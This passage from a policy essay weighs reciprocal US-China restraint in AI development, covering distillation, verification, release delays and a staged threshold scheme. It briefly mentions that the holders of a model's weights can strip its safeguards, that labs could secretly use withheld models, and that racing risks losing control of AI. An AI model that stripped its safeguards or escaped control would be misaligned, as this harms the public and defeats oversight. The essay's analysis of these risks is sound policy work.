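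ChinaTalk takes all this as a reason for the United States to regulate on its own, without necessarily waiting for an agreement. That may be good advice, but it isn't GRIT, since a Chinese laboratory that slows down because it has less to copy isn't reciprocating, and its government has no reason to feel safer. Officials in Beijing might reasonably see a release delay as one more way of cutting China off from American AI.

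### Doubts about the estimate

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI models disagree. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. Global Times preferred a figure from Stanford, which put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent. Converting that figure into months would require knowing how fast the scores rise.

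The conversion from computing power to time is also uncertain. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage equals 14 to 29 months, compared with the Institute for Progress's figure of 13. The larger figures would leave more Chinese progress to explain, and drafting is only one possible explanation. Chinese laboratories may also use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, but there is too little evidence on how much distillation contributes to rule out either explanation.

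Saif Khan, an American policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate fits ChinaTalk's figures but adds little independent support, because he has worked with the Institute for Progress. Some people doubt that Chinese companies distil American models on such a scale. In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), the researcher Zilan Qian says it is probably overblown to suppose that all the accounts on China's grey market are used for systematic copying.

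The average lead can also differ from the lead in the abilities that matter most. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes large gains from distillation in some areas and small ones in others. ChinaTalk's own view is that Chinese laboratories have followed most closely in agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over long tasks. The American lead may therefore be shortest where a slowdown would be most useful, since the same skill is used for hacking and for building the next generation of AI.

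Anthropic says its recent defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, delaying an American release would deprive Chinese laboratories of little additional data. American companies would keep their lead in the best models, but their lead in products on sale would shrink by the length of the delay.

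Finally, the estimate treats China's dependence as fixed. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could help a company catch up but would hardly ever put it ahead. If American progress slowed, other Chinese companies would have the same reason to do more original work. They would also keep learning in ways that a release delay doesn't prevent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public hints among these, and notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

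Most of these doubts are about the number of months. The claim that China would slow down somewhat if the United States did is much safer than the claim that it would slow down by six and a half months. The weaker claim is safest for a short delay, which would give Chinese companies little time to change their habits.

### What a rival could see

No AI restraint is as easy to check from abroad as a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests.

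| Restraint | What a rival can see from outside | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No atmospheric nuclear tests | Almost any explosion | Preparations and underground tests |
| No large training run | A big data centre and signs of activity | What the chips are doing |
| A cap on computing power | Large known sites and some chip sales | Secret or rented sites |
| A delayed release | The release date | When the model was ready, and who is already using it |
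| An inspection visit | What the hosts show that day | Other sites and later changes |

Barnett and Scher (2025) judged in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects for now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warned that this could change. Even now, satellite images can reveal a data centre more easily than they can show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

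*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says that to verify a restraint on AI, a rival needs to know both that the systems it has been shown really have the promised limits and that there are no powerful systems it hasn't been shown. The second requires something like a count of all the large computing sites in the country. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The technology is meant to stop smuggling, but it could also help with a count. It would miss the Chinese-made chips that Beijing wants its companies to use instead.

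Inspectors would also have trouble knowing where to go. A secret training run may produce no signal comparable to the tremor from an underground test, so inspectors would have to stay permanently at the known sites and hope to learn about the others. What they find can go out of date quickly, since anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can easily undo many of its safeguards. The more an inspector sees, the more a company risks revealing, which is a problem for American companies trying to prevent copying.

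A delayed release proves restraint only if outsiders know when the model was ready, although anyone can see that it isn't on sale. Anthropic gave selected institutions early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, before any wider release. A Chinese official who heard that the next such model was on hold for safety would want to know whether American intelligence agencies already had access to it.

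### Whether lost time comes back

A country that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps the ones it has and can resume testing later. An AI company that delays training also keeps its existing models, but they lose value as its rivals improve theirs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress and several colleagues write that AI capabilities are doubling about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a company that loses three months has about 74 per cent of the software development capability it would otherwise have had and 66 per cent of the cybersecurity capability.

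Once the company resumes, it doesn't fall further behind in months if everyone moves at the same speed. But it won't regain the three months without extra effort. By the formula above, making them up through computing power alone would take nearly twice as many chips, relative to the rival's. That is a large increase, though not impossible for an industry that keeps adding data centres. During the delay, the company's chips can still run existing models for customers or test new ones. This is close to the pacing that Fist and colleagues want, in which companies move resources away from the riskiest research rather than stop working.

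A release delay is easier to reverse, because the company has the finished model and can put it on sale the next day. The company loses some revenue, but ChinaTalk argues that this money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors. A release is much harder to reverse, which matters when a model's dangers are unknown. This is especially true if the developer publishes the weights, as most Chinese companies do with their best models, because other people then have copies that no later agreement can recall.

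If AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, a small lead could compound into a large one, and a month's delay would then be much harder to make up than it is today. This gives governments a reason to try small delays early, while they can still recover from mistakes, and to refuse long ones later.

### Promises about a future lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince China that it would not use a great lead in AI to threaten China's survival. They call this restraint, and they leave aside slowing down to avoid such a lead, which they treat as a separate strategy. They worry that Beijing might attack first if it expected American AI to make China defenceless. It isn't clear that any AI system could do that, as they stress, but a government might act on the fear anyway.

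Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a promise that looks like a large sacrifice today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that the people making the promise may leave office or change their minds, particularly once they could dominate everyone else. Kydd's reassurance game left out the type-shift problem. It could be worse with AI than it was for Kennedy and Khrushchev, because neither of them acquired anything like the power Patell and Guest have in mind.

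Their appendix shows why an ordinary sacrifice doesn't help. Suppose the United States would lose 5 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 20 from dominating China. A peaceful government would give up as much as 5 in advance to prevent the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 25, since it would avoid the war and dominate China later. Beijing therefore learns nothing from any sacrifice that a peaceful government would be willing to make. In the earlier example, scrapping bombers hurt an aggressive government more than a peaceful one. Here both lose the same amount, and the aggressive one gains more from being trusted.

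A large enough penalty for breaking the promise works better. With these numbers, a penalty of 20 or more would give even an aggressive government no reason to attack. Beijing still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but it would have less need to know. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, especially if American voters like the results of the broken promise.

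Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several remedies:

- Regular diplomacy proves little by itself, but repeated contact would give Beijing a chance to notice a change in American intentions.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action.
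- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word.
- More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that work only in defence, or systems that shut down American data centres automatically after an American first strike.

Each remedy has a weakness. A later model may lack the safeguards of an earlier one, chips held abroad may be worth little compared with world domination, and someone could trick an automatic system into detecting a false attack or missing a real one. Patell and Guest think a package of remedies might still work in realistic conditions, because China is unsure whether AI can confer such power and whether the United States would abuse it. China would need only enough reassurance to make war look worse than waiting.

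Their argument about sacrifices also applies to some forms of pacing. An aggressive government could easily accept a release delay that leaves its lead in the best models intact. A limit on computing power would be more convincing because it reduces the lead itself, which matters more to a government that hopes to dominate than to one that wants only to be safe. So a release delay, which ChinaTalk considers the smaller sacrifice for the United States, would also reassure China less.

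### To race or not

People who want the United States to race point to its small lead over China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". If AI systems soon help to build better ones, a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* adds that hacking has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, because a country with much weaker AI might be unable to retaliate in kind.

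A lead could also help diplomacy. Noahpinion thinks China would more readily cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead, and Anthropic hopes that a commanding lead by 2028 would avoid a destabilizing neck-and-neck race. China Books Review's *Before parity* draws the opposite lesson from the cold war and predicts no credible conversation about controlling AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Cold war examples support both views. The Soviets signed the test ban while well behind in missiles, but agreed to limit missiles only when they had nearly caught up. A weaker side may accept a rule that spares it an expensive contest, as long as the rule doesn't make its inferiority permanent.

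The case against racing doesn't depend on trusting China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers: the United States might lose the race, provoke a war, or build something that nobody can control. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore each believe they were ahead and expect to win a confrontation.

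They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. Chan similarly testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into machines. If that is right, an American race to superintelligence could prompt China to compete when it otherwise might not. But Chinese priorities could change quickly if the technology did, and some Chinese developers already talk about building general intelligence. China's shortage of chips may also partly explain its present caution.

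The danger of losing control of AI could turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier, a side that arms while its rival holds back gets 4, and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose that getting ahead in AI also brings a chance *q* of losing control, which is worth −10. Getting ahead is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 4 − 14*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* is greater than about 7 per cent. A government would then rather hold back if its rival does. The payoffs are arbitrary, but many disagreements about racing come from different estimates of *q*. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent will disagree about pacing even if they agree about China.

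American and Chinese officials would also each have to believe that the other side took the danger seriously. So far, neither government has given the other much reason to believe it.

Astral Codex Ten argued that safety regulation would make too little difference to decide the race with China, because the United States is so far ahead in chips. ChinaTalk's estimate supports the same conclusion for short delays. Neither covers a long American halt that China ignored, the case supporters of racing fear most.

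### A delay above a threshold

Two proposals from 2026 could be developed into a GRIT sequence. China Books Review suggested that when a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, its developer should observe a "defensive catch-up period" in which others can repair their software. China would promise to do the same if one of its models overtook the American ones. Fist and colleagues proposed setting thresholds for automated AI research and steering companies that cross one toward safer work, though they aren't sure that such pacing would do more good than harm.

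China Books Review's version is flawed as an exchange because China is behind, so a promise that applies only when it gets ahead would require nothing of it for now. A fixed threshold would be better, such as matching Mythos at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will reach that level soon, which would give Beijing something to hold back.

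The hypothetical sequence below uses such a threshold. The American government acts first and requires all its frontier developers to comply, so that none gains an advantage from another's restraint.

| Stage | American step | How China checks | Answer hoped for | How the United States checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Holds each model above the threshold for 30 days before release | Outside evaluators publish the date it was ready | A Chinese developer holds a finished model for 30 days | A digital fingerprint filed in advance |
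| 2 | Extends the delay to 60 days and shares software repairs with Chinese firms | The firms receive the repairs | China extends its delay and reports flaws it finds | American firms receive the reports |
| 3 | Waits 30 days before using such a model in AI research | Evaluators inside the companies read usage records | China adopts the same wait | Evaluators whom both sides accept |
| 4 | Cuts computing power for frontier training by a quarter | Meters and visits at large data centres | China caps its largest training runs | Meters and visits there |

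Washington would announce a general policy of reducing the danger from AI. It would then announce stage 1, give a date for it, and invite China to respond in some form. It would keep the later stages secret, following Osgood's rule on surprise. If China responded with a different kind of step, such as sharing its test methods or reporting an accident through the new incident channel, Washington would still move to stage 2.

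The Chinese step in stage 1 is easier to verify than the American one. When a Chinese developer finished a model, it could file a fingerprint with a third party. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if the files do. If the developer published the weights a month later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it had waited. Most American companies don't publish their weights, so China would have to rely on evaluators. If it didn't trust American evaluators, Washington could invite some from a country that both governments accept.

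Shared repairs benefit China directly in stage 2 by making its banks and power stations safer from hackers. They also counter the suspicion that the Americans are using the delay to hoard a weapon. China Books Review went further and suggested letting selected Chinese firms have their own software tested with Mythos, under the supervision of Anthropic's engineers. That offer would probably be too generous as a first step.

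The lead over China takes the place of Osgood's deterrent. Suppose Washington decides that it must stay at least four months ahead, the smallest gap Epoch has recorded. With a lead of seven months, it can lose three. The first two stages would take almost none of this, for the reasons ChinaTalk gives. If two new models a year cross the threshold, stage 3 could shorten the lead by up to two months in its first year. According to the earlier table, stage 4 would shorten it by about 0.7 to 1.3 months. If China did nothing, the two stages together could exceed the three-month limit. Washington should therefore take stage 4 only after China has matched stage 3, because equal waits by both countries leave the lead roughly unchanged.

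Washington should also stop adding steps if China hasn't responded after two models have gone through the 30-day delay. It might keep the delay, since the time would still be useful for repairing American software. If a Chinese company publishes a model above the threshold while an American one is waiting, Washington would release the waiting model at once, say why, and repeat the offer for the next one. It would not tighten chip export controls as punishment, because that would go well beyond a proportionate response.

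Hidden cheating is the greater danger in stage 3, where a laboratory could claim to be waiting while using a better model in its own research. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme did not leave the United States defenceless, but a secret AI violation might increase the violator's lead every month. So the evaluators would need to be working on both sides before the wait began, and negotiating their access could easily take as long as the test-ban talks did.

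China is most likely to answer the first stage, because it may have its own reasons to hold back powerful models. Reuters reported in 2026, according to Thorbecke, that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones. The cold war cases suggest that rivals reciprocate most readily when they already want to take the matching step. But Washington would learn little about China's intentions from a delay that China wanted anyway.

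The burden would fall more heavily on smaller Chinese developers. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have other income and could afford to wait. Mint reports that smaller ones, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have to keep releasing models to raise the money they need to operate. For them even a 30-day wait might be a serious sacrifice, and Beijing would have to persuade or compensate them.

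American chip controls also make Chinese restraint harder to recognize. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November rule threatens roughly a fifth of China's computing power, and Z.ai has already postponed releases for lack of chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Chinese training slowed after an American initiative, officials in Washington couldn't tell whether China had reciprocated or had run out of chips. A finished model left unpublished for a month would be clearer evidence, since a shortage of chips for training can't explain the delay.
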